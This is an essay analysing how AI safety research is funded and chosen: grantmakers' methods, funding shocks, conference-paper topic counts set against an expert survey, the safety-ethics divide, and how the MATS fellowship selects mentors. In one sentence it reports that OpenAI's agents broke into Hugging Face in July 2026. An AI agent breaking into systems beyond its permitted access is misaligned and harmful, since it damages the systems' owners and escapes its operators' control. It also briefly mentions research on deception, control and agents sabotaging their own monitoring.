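Coefficient Giving has a formal bar for its grants: a dollar should help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. This bar guides AI safety grants less than one might expect. 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers in the area as relying mostly on personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and how similar grants turned out. They save calculations for narrower questions, such as how many people will come to a conference. This is understandable, since nobody knows how much each additional dollar would achieve, which a proper calculation requires. But it leaves outsiders with no calculation they can redo to check how grantmakers rank, say, control against interpretability.

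### Whether other funders would have chosen the same things

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the best comparison with Open Philanthropy, because it gives to many of the same organisations but decides differently. It hires evaluators for a month or two at a time, and donors choose whose recommendations to follow. In 2024 it gave nearly $20 million, including $13.2 million to AI safety. In a 2023 count, its median grant was about $100,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

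The developers of its software now offer a version to any donor through a platform called Lightcone Commons. Funders see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their giving in that round. If one is giving $6 million and the other $2 million, they pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project. This rule addresses the problem of donors waiting for others to pay for the obvious projects so that they have more money for projects only they care about. If every donor waits, the obvious projects are underfunded. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that never applied. The developers have used the earlier software to distribute over $100 million.

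The two systems' judgments differ often enough to puzzle people who know both. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as an evaluator for the fund, raised this in a reply to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the 2026 appeal for applicants by Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser. Alexander said he could name five organisations off the top of his head that could each use another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient Giving was so short of staff to find such opportunities if temporary evaluators could find them in a month. He also asked whether the fund was doing harm by relying on temporary evaluators, if the job was too hard for them.

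Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can still have a gap in its budget. It may be trying to find other donors, its next project may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or staff may not have got to it yet. His own organisation was happy to support many of the fund's recent grantees. He didn't know others, and he had private information that made him doubtful about some. By this account, the two funders agree on a core of established groups and differ on newer or odder projects. Nobody has published a count of how often their choices match.

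Some smaller grantmakers also reject the core. One of them, who mostly gives less than $50,000 at a time, wrote in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* that evaluations had received far too much money and that most interpretability research was harmful to fund, because understanding a model's workings will help people make it more powerful before it helps them make it safe. Open Philanthropy spent most of its 2024 technical funding on evaluations and devoted a third of its 2025 list to looking inside models. Informed funders therefore disagree sharply about the two best-known areas, but one side has hundreds of times as much to spend.

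Foundations outside this circle fund different problems. Humanity AI (2026) is a $500 million, five-year programme whose founders include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations. In September 2026 it offered $10 million for projects on education, on labour and the economy, and on the arts, and asked for communities rather than specialists to set the goals. One of its aims is security for people and communities. If AI safety included that, the programme's average of $100 million a year would make it one of the biggest funders in the field, but under the narrower definition it hardly counts. Well-informed people at these foundations have looked at AI and chosen other problems. Their choice may reflect different values more than different evidence, and no amount of evidence about misaligned AI would settle whether a programme for teachers was a better use of the money.

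### Money that depends on two companies' shares

Far more money may be coming. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates that the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, and the pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff add up to some $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would be about $37 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

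Ransohoff's 10% assumption is the weakest part of the estimate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away about 1% to 1.5% a year, even with much public encouragement. On $370 billion, that is $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion. He also worried about donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, though Reich noted that some accounts still pay out nothing for decades. If a tenth of the giving goes to AI safety, the field gets $3.7 billion a year by Ransohoff's assumption and roughly half a billion by Reich's. The lower figure is less than Coefficient Giving is already committing.

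The new money could make the field less dependent on one funder. Berger expected donors to follow the advice of established organisations like his well under half the time. The OpenAI Foundation controls roughly half the assets and makes its own choices. It has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026 across all its causes, including one it calls AI resilience. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the foundation's subjects overlap a good deal with those of his own organisation, so more funders need not mean more variety.

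This funding depends on the value of two companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

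While the companies do well, this dependence can make funding appear to respond to need, because fast progress makes the shares more valuable and the risks more pressing. If a serious accident, or a law passed because of one, drove the shares down, donors would have less to give just as the case for safety research became stronger. They could reduce this risk by selling early and holding other assets. Grantmakers can also help by paying for several years at once, as Coefficient Giving did with Epoch.

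### Three times the money moved

When a funder disappears or changes course, we can check whether anything about the problem had changed. There have been three good cases since 2022, and evidence about risk explains little of the change in funding in any of them.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, which made it one of the field's main funders. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in all of 2023. In November 2022 the exchange went bankrupt and the fund closed. Many grantees who had received money after 11 August had to give it back.

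Nobody had learned anything about AI that would have justified either the surge in funding or its sudden end. It is less clear what happened to the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave around $30 million to AI safety in 2023, about as much as the Future Fund had given during its brief existence, but it chose its own grantees, so total funding can recover while particular projects end. Unlike a laboratory with several donors, a person living on a single grant often could not wait for the next funding round.

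Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is a clearer case because it published its reasons. In 2024 it decided to leave a handful of topics that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Its leaders had taken on too many subjects and wanted to keep those they believed in and had time for. Good Ventures told the affected groups that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and admitted that it was very likely leaving good opportunities behind.

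The cuts included research on whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration, a subject known as digital minds. It is at the edge of AI safety because the possible victims are the systems themselves. Staff at Open Philanthropy had wanted to explore the subject, but the foundation that supplied their money decided not to pay for it. Moskovitz explained in public comments that the cuts were in areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. He said that he considered digital minds worthy of moral concern and hoped another donor would step in. This is an unusually clear case of grantmakers who had studied a subject disagreeing with the donor they advised, and the donor's view determined the funding.

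Other donors stepped in after about a year. In May 2025 a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, who called the area seriously overlooked, announced a joint programme with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures to offer research fellowships and fund practical projects (zdgroff, 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*). Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* was still seeking about $2.5 million for projects that had passed its checks. The Navigation Fund then handed its part of the work to the Astera Institute (Longview Philanthropy, *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*), so even the replacement donors changed within a year or so. In July 2026 Longview opened a second call, which zdgroff (2026) described in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* as much the same as the first, with a few changes.

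By then the original donor, Good Ventures, was again willing to consider grants on digital minds, as Open Philanthropy reported in October 2025. Anthropic had released Claude 4 that May and published a 123-page assessment of it, 22 pages of which dealt with whether the model might matter morally. That may have made the subject look more respectable, which is some reason to fund it. But it is hard to name a discovery in the sixteen months before October 2025 that turned the research from a poor choice into a reasonable one.

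The third case is **governments**. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new emphasis on voluntary standards, national security and the competitiveness of American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation.

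Neither government pointed to new findings that bias had become less harmful. A new administration had taken office in the United States in January, and politics explains the timing much better than research does. The technical work continued in both countries, and the new names protected it to some extent. American staff kept testing models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons development, and the British institute launched the Alignment Project within months of dropping "safety" from its name. In September 2026 Berger saw a different problem, which was that government institutes had found it hard to keep their staff. Irving's move from the British institute to a charity that could offer him $160 million fits that description. He is now working on similar problems, funded by a philanthropist instead of taxpayers.

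The cases differ in how quickly someone filled the gap. Digital minds research was cheap enough for a few donors with a particular interest in it to keep it going. The British institute had a government budget and only had to describe its work differently. The people hit hardest by the FTX collapse had to raise large sums quickly in a field with the equivalent of two or three funders.

### Does donor money manufacture the concern?

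David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has made a much broader accusation. According to Fortune (2025), he argued in November 2025 that a small group of donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who has listed hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to four people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She estimates their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy spending far more than the rest.

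The claim about concentration is right, as the 2024 list shows, but the billion-dollar figure needs more care. Weiss-Blatt explained in a post on X that her two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Adding it brings the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, of which it makes up 57% and 43%. The money was a gift of cryptocurrency, which one observer guessed the institute could sell for only about half its face value. The institute is also spending it slowly, with an estimated $5 million in AI safety grants in 2024. An endowment of that size can buy plenty of influence later, but unspent money couldn't have manufactured much public opinion.

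The total also mixes activities that would affect opinion very differently. A grant to build a benchmark of hacking ability, a salary for a doctoral student in interpretability and an advertisement calling for a moratorium all count as money for "existential risk". The voters whose distrust Sacks wanted to explain would not see most of the technical safety work that Open Philanthropy paid for. But campaigning, which is meant to change minds, is a growing part of the spending. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), published in the month before the 2026 elections, described safety-minded donors as a force in American campaigns.

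Open Philanthropy rejected the accusation when Sacks made it. Berger's account, given to Smith the following year, reverses the order of events. When his organisation took up AI safety about ten years earlier, people found the interest strange. Its staff thought that a disaster was unlikely but that the stakes were large enough to justify some attention. He argues that events have since borne them out, and he can point to cases like the Hugging Face break-in. He is not a neutral judge of his own grants. But the early figures support him on the sequence, since people were already worrying about superintelligence in 2014, when the entire field cost $1.75 million, and donors then paid for much more work on it.

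Changes in funding also offer a rough test of whether donors were producing the concern. If they were, it should have weakened when they left. FTX's funding ended in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in the following year AI risk received more attention from governments and newspapers than ever before. Interest in digital minds grew while its largest potential donor was refusing to fund it. Neither case is a clean experiment, because other funders remained and much else was changing, but they suggest that new AI systems affect public concern at least as much as grants do.

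A narrower charge holds up better, that funding determines which worries have full-time staff, press officers and reports ready when journalists call. Funding also creates conflicts of interest unrelated to exaggeration. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looks at SaferAI, an organisation that rates the safety practices of AI companies. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on technical projects, including its rating method. SaferAI has downgraded companies three times, so it isn't simply doing its funder a favour. The objection is that no rule requires anyone to disclose such ties, whereas an early investor in a drug company who paid for tests of its drug would have to disclose theirs.

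Sacks suspects donors of paying people to make AI look dangerous, but an investor in Anthropic would gain if that one company looked safe. Grant records can show that both kinds of donor exist and how much they give, but not what the recipients would have believed without the money. To judge that, it helps to know how worried AI researchers who have never had a grant from any of these donors are.

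## What gets published, compared with what experts say matters

In 2016, when total spending on AI safety was about $6.6 million a year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much priority society should give to safety research. Of those who answered, 47% said it should get more than it was getting. That share was 68% in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, and 70% when Grace and colleagues asked again in 2023.

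Few of these people could have had a safety grant to protect, since even in 2023 only about 1.5% of papers at leading conferences were about AI safety, narrowly defined. The timing also suggests that donors didn't create the concern, because most of the increase came by 2019 and most of the money came later.

The surveys have weaknesses. Only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 replied, and those who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. It is also easy to want more safety research when nobody asks what should get less. The answers are still good evidence that concern reaches well beyond funded insiders, but they provide little evidence about which safety problems deserve the work, because the question covered safety research as a whole.

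### What conference papers are about

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) has the most detailed count of topics. It covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. In a second pass, a model removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing and gave the others a topic. Silva and Oduro defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A method that makes a small image classifier more dependable counts as reliability.

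By this count, safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The sharpest rise was from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a paper takes about a year to write and get accepted, so researchers seem to have reacted quickly to the new systems. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which grouped papers by similarity of meaning, also found the steepest growth in safety and robustness.

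Three topics make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years. Interpretability has 761, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and alignment training, which adjusts how a model behaves, has 398. Silva and Oduro found only 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk. Together, those four topics make up 1.3% of the safety papers, though they are among the closest to the catastrophes that safety advocates publicly warn about.

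The count probably exaggerates how neglected they are. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where I would expect many tests of dangerous capabilities to appear. They also assigned each paper only one main topic, so a paper that used interpretability to catch a deceptive model might count only as interpretability. And they counted general research on how models represent information as safety research, even when it used toy models, so work done out of curiosity about neural networks adds to the interpretability total.

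In 2020, more than half of safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025 a third were, while 60% were about testing, attacking or restraining them. This shift is some evidence that research responds to need, since millions of people could by then misuse a chatbot. But a topic's share can shrink without researchers doing less work on it. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agency, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, and Silva and Oduro say it "almost disappeared". Applied to the yearly totals, those shares come to six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so the amount of work hardly changed while the rest of the field grew.

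Convenience probably explains part of the concentration on a few topics. About 94% of safety papers measure their results with automated metrics, while around 1% study people and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) pointed out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that interpretability research lends itself to publication and does not require the largest models, which universities often cannot get. By contrast, testing whether a company's newest agent would sabotage its own monitoring requires access to that agent. A researcher who needs three papers to get a job has good reason to choose interpretability, regardless of how important either topic is or who funds it.

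### Why two counts of the same papers disagree

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, covered many of the same conferences and years but defined safety differently. They started with 102,329 papers, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. The safety list includes "power-seeking" and "scalable oversight" but also "testing" and "validation".

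Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on 4,317 papers that appear in both. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels, but put only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's filter had labelled as safety in their own safety class. They put 31% of those papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

Roytburg and Miller follow an older tradition in which robustness, such as an image classifier's ability to cope with unfamiliar photographs, is one of the central problems of safety. Silva and Oduro keep it separate so that ordinary product improvements do not look like progress on safety. Both choices are defensible, but they affect how large the growth looks. Silva and Oduro's narrow category grew about thirteenfold as a share of all papers in five years. *Brainrot* (2026), which uses a broad definition, puts safety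 at about 9% of papers in 2022 and 12% in 2025. People can therefore cite a count whether they say that safety has suddenly taken over AI research or that it has long been a normal part of it.

Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection, 83.1% of co-authorships linked people in the same category. Their own figures support a milder description than "schism", their term for the result. Just over half of those authors had work that matched both sets of keywords. A chain of up to five co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, which is less than the 21.5% expected by chance but slightly more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers.

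Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people connect AI safety and AI ethics needs a similar correction. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, and little of it from the split between the fields. Researchers do prefer to work within their own field, but the two fields are still connected.

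### What AI companies publish

Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. The largest group, 39%, tried to improve human feedback, the technique of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. One paper studied "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to experiment on them. No paper was mainly about control or multi-agent safety.

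The review attributes this pattern to three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Human feedback serves all three, because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers or break the law, and much more pleasant to use. Multi-agent safety does worse on the first two. When several companies' systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear whom to blame, so customers and regulators find it hard to reward a company for preventing the harm. Model organisms can hurt the company that builds them. A demonstration that its models can deceive people might alarm the public, and a court might treat it as proof that the company knew about the danger.

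Evaluations are a special case because companies have good reasons to run them but equally good reasons to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues argued that governments and philanthropists should support evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them, as a check on the tests companies design for their own products.

They also predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design", which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system is safe, might progress slowly without outside money. Companies, they predicted, would take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising. They seem to have been right about control. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Redwood Research developed the approach with money from several donors, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that Google DeepMind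 had endorsed it by 2025. Donors funded work in an area that companies had left empty, until one of them saw its value, which is what defenders of independent funding hope for.

Eighty papers are a small sample, and companies keep some safety work secret. Delaney and colleagues' search method also missed relevant research by Google DeepMind, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) nevertheless found similar gaps in a larger sample. It covers work on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and uses a broader category, safety and reliability, which made up 20% of company papers (255 of 1,272) and 14% of academic ones (438 of 3,140). Company papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, with very little on risks after release and almost nothing on agents, although companies were already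 building and selling them.

Companies published proportionally more safety research than universities did, but much of it was on problems whose solutions also improved their products. This suggests that commercial interest, rather than chance, influenced which problems they studied. Both counts end before most of the recent spread of AI agents, and companies may have changed what they study since then.

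### Where specialists would put the next $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts which of 105 areas of technical research deserved more money, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew well. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers on these topics, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Of those who gave their background, about half worked in universities and most of the others in industry or non-profit organisations.

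Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The one for importance was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The one for tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the averages:

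promise = average importance × average tractability,

with a maximum of 25.

This comes close to the rule for the next dollar, because a question about an extra $10 million already takes neglectedness into account. Multiplying the ratings is cruder, because "strongly agree" is not worth five times as much as "strongly disagree". An area that scores 20 is therefore not necessarily twice as good an investment as one that scores 10.

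Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. The lowest scores went to mathematical questions about how neural networks learn. For example, the study of "loss landscapes" (the surfaces on which training searches for good settings) scored 4.7. The table compares selected areas, including the top eight, with the nearest topics in Silva and Oduro's count.

| Area in the expert survey | Promise | Nearest topic in the paper count | Papers, 2020–25 | Share of safety papers |
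|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 21.3 | none | – | – |
| Tests for help with weapons; tests for hacking ability | 20.2; 19.1 | dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk | 12 | 0.5% |
| Tests for deception; finding hidden abilities | 20.2; 18.6 | scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Monitoring AI agents | 19.7 | monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent evaluations; multi-agent security | 18.4; 18.3 | multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
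| Controlling untrusted models | 17.0 | control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Applying interpretability; analysing features and circuits | 17.5; 10.9 | interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Defending against jailbreaks | 12.2 | red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 549 | 25.2% |

Seven of the top eight areas have counterparts in the paper count, which together contain only 63 papers, or 2.9% of the total. The matching is rough. Multi-agent safety and control mean much the same in both studies, but "monitoring" in the paper count is not limited to agents, and a test for hidden abilities could fall under several topics. The interpretability row combines one area the experts liked with another they did not. Forecasting new abilities has no counterpart because Silva and Oduro would probably have classed most of it as general machine learning.

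The ranking by promise score is also fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, the area would have dropped from first place to joint fourth. The score for finding hidden abilities is more reliable because 16 people rated that area and largely agreed. The scores for evaluation methods in general, which averaged 17.4 from 14 or 15 people, are also more reliable. The broad preference for practical evaluations over theory is therefore more believable than the exact order.

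Even if the experts' scores are accurate, an area can be rated highly and have few papers without anyone having made a mistake. The experts judged what extra money could do from 2025 onwards, while the papers go back to 2020, when there were few AI agents to monitor. Research would be failing to match what matters if the experts were right and researchers still ignored those areas several years later.

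On evaluations, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was closer to the experts' views than the published literature was. Very few conference papers are about evaluations, but evaluations received most of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024, and the experts thought they should get still more.

### Experts who rate their own fields

Experts may rate highly whatever they are paid to work on. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the answers were anonymous. They hoped that asking everyone to rate their own field would make the bias more uniform. If all specialists overrate their own area by about the same amount, every score rises and the order stays much the same. The ranking becomes misleading only if some groups overrate their area more than others do.

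Interpretability researchers seem to have rated their own field fairly harshly, and would have rated it higher if they were only defending their salaries. Seven or eight people rated most areas of interpretability, and they gave much higher scores to testing and applying its methods than to analysing features and circuits, which is central to the mechanistic approach. They also disagreed about features and circuits more than respondents did about nearly any other area. The few who rated the theory of how networks learn put parts of it at the very bottom.

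Every area of multi-agent safety finished in the top 30, with between four and seven people rating each one. The field may be important, and the near absence of papers suggests it is neglected. But people who choose such an unfashionable subject may also believe in it more strongly than most specialists believe in theirs.

The company review and the survey both found that multi-agent safety needed outside money. Researchers at the same think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, led both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be. The survey adds the judgement of outside experts, but only a handful of them.

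### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

These comparisons depend on what counts as safety. Many ethics researchers say the usual definition leaves out people whom AI systems are already harming. Silva and Oduro make this case by drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he stood for all humanity. In their view, AI safety treats harms that could reach such men as catastrophes and harms to Black communities as mere "bias". They note that most companies' safety policies set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

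Silva and Oduro's counts offer some support for this. About 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of the difference comes from their sorting rules, which put papers on social bias in language models under ethics unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem.

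Their best evidence does not depend on those rules. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race, whichever class they fell into, describe racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others are about failures of safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English, but researchers publish them as ethics. Researchers in the two fields write fewer papers together than would be expected by chance, so the people who design the filters may be slow to hear about these failures.

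Ethics researchers also argue that concern about human extinction takes talent, money and attention away from people who are suffering now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The paper counts do not show this happening. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. The counts don't show whether ethics papers would have grown faster without competition from safety, and they don't measure grants or press coverage. But extinction does not dominate the safety literature either. By Silva and Oduro's count, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind.

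Some engineers object to ethics research for a different reason. They say a demand for justice or inclusion may be right, but it often does not tell anyone what to change in a model or its training. A defender of the narrow definition could add that if the field covers every harm from AI, researchers can no longer tell which problems belong to it. These are reasons to divide the labour, but not to think that the harms outside the narrow definition matter less.

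O'Brien and colleagues' expert survey included 20 areas under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, but all 20 were left out of the final ranking because too few people rated them. A funder who saw only the final list could mistake missing answers for low scores. The survey's definition of severe harm can also affect the ranking. A hiring system that unfairly rejects a million applicants may not meet the definition, because it kills nobody and its cost may never appear as a $10 billion loss.

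AI safety and AI ethics share many problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found that both cover opaque decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The abstracts have also become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers, although AI writing tools may be making all the writing sound similar. A funder can support work on these shared problems without deciding which side is right. The choice is harder for subjects studied almost entirely by one field, such as collusion among AI agents in safety and the algorithmic management of workers in ethics.

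Other harms get little attention from either field. *Brainrot* counted 10 papers on problems such as deskilling and addiction among 18,000 AI papers in 2025. Products people use every day can already cause these harms, but the harms build up slowly and rarely produce a single disaster. A donor looking for a neglected problem could start there, though the low count doesn't establish whether more research would help.

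## How training programmes and community ties steer newcomers

Grants and papers reflect the choices of people already in the field. Many of these people entered through a student group, an introductory course or a fellowship, and the donors who fund the research also pay for much of this training.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run one of the main fellowships, took this route. He organised an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021, then took an introductory AI safety course that now belongs to BlueDot Impact. He and four others from the course joined a two-month research programme, and by its next round he was choosing the mentors. Student groups still bring people in. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, which included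 talk about careers.

The programme Kidd joined, MATS, pays newcomers to do research with an experienced mentor for ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, recommends MATS and a similar programme, SPAR, for a first project. MATS had 98 trainees and 57 mentors in summer 2025. A year later it had 120 places and, according to MATS (2026), about 2,200 applicants. It now runs three rounds a year. Autumn trainees received $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and a computing budget. Its donors in 2024 included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

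MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished its training programme before 2026 now work on AI alignment, transparency or security. The programme has produced more than 215 publications in four years. One alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, founded Apollo Research and told MATS that it "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

### How one cohort got its topics

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose trainees, and trainees often choose projects. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 trainees in total, but MATS planned to take only 80. Its staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers scored would-be mentors from 1 to 10, mostly in the areas they knew. Staff generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7, and chose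 among those between 5 and 7 partly to widen the range of research.

| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Trainees | Trainees per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency (including agent foundations) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

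If MATS had divided the 77 places in proportion to the number of mentors who applied in each area, oversight and control would have received 16 trainees instead of 24, and governance 13 instead of 8. Interpretability's share fell sharply when staff chose the mentors, then rose partway back when staff decided how many trainees each mentor would get. The new trainees took no part in either decision, though earlier trainees' ratings of returning mentors counted towards how many trainees those mentors got.

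The advisers don't seem to have favoured their own subjects, since half of them worked on some kind of interpretability, which had the lowest acceptance rate. They may have been strict about a subject they knew, as interpretability researchers were in the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Policy also played a part, as MATS had decided after the previous winter's cohort to set up the advisory board and move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

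That decision suggests that MATS is responsive, because it came before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which did not star most work on understanding models' internals. It is harder to say whether MATS was responding to evidence or to a change of fashion, because a wish for balance would have led to the same decision even if interpretability had been going well.

Trainees have some freedom, but usually within limits that a mentor sets. MATS groups them into "streams", each with one or more mentors and a shared agenda. In MATS's descriptions for summer 2026 applicants, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks said they would assign the project's direction, while a mentor in control research offered several projects and was open to other ideas. In one large stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere present projects at a single session, and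 trainees have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. People from that stream often go on to work at these organisations.

### Whose judgement the advisers bring

Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, how this system arose. For the first cohort he ran, he picked mentors whose writing had impressed him or who were often around the Berkeley offices where he worked. When the next cohort was due to grow from 30 to 60, this struck him as "a very arbitrary way" to settle the future of AI safety. He worried about founder effects, a form of path dependence in which whatever a young field emphasises at the start can shape it for years.

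Kidd's remedy was to find out how Coefficient Giving made its decisions and build a better version of that process. He assembled a committee of the kind of experts the funder consulted, and the funder liked the result and gave MATS more money. Haimes called this a possible red flag. Kidd replied that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving, so it worked almost like a grantmaker distributing the funder's money. He said that some smaller funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, were choosier about topics because they were trying to fill gaps that Coefficient Giving had left, but that they found few.

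Both men have a point. Nobody at Coefficient Giving needs to tell MATS what to study, and a committee of specialists probably judges mentors better than one young physicist who had read good blog posts. But if the funder and the programme consult the same sort of people, the programme adds little independent judgement. In the earlier example, having five funders gave no advantage once they all relied on one adviser.

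The same circle also helps judge whether the programme has worked. Kidd said that MATS looks at where its alumni get jobs and asks its committee which organisations are the best. It can also treat later funding from Coefficient Giving as a sign of success, though he called that signal only "somewhat independent". He also looks at citations and at the research's influence on policy. These are useful checks, although a paper can be cited often because many people are writing about a fashionable topic.

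MATS has since enlarged the committee. About 30 advisers reviewed 275 would-be mentors for summer 2026. Staff accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%. For those in between, they used past trainees' ratings and a list of less popular approaches they wanted to support. Kidd thought 20 such long shots could add up to a large part of the programme.

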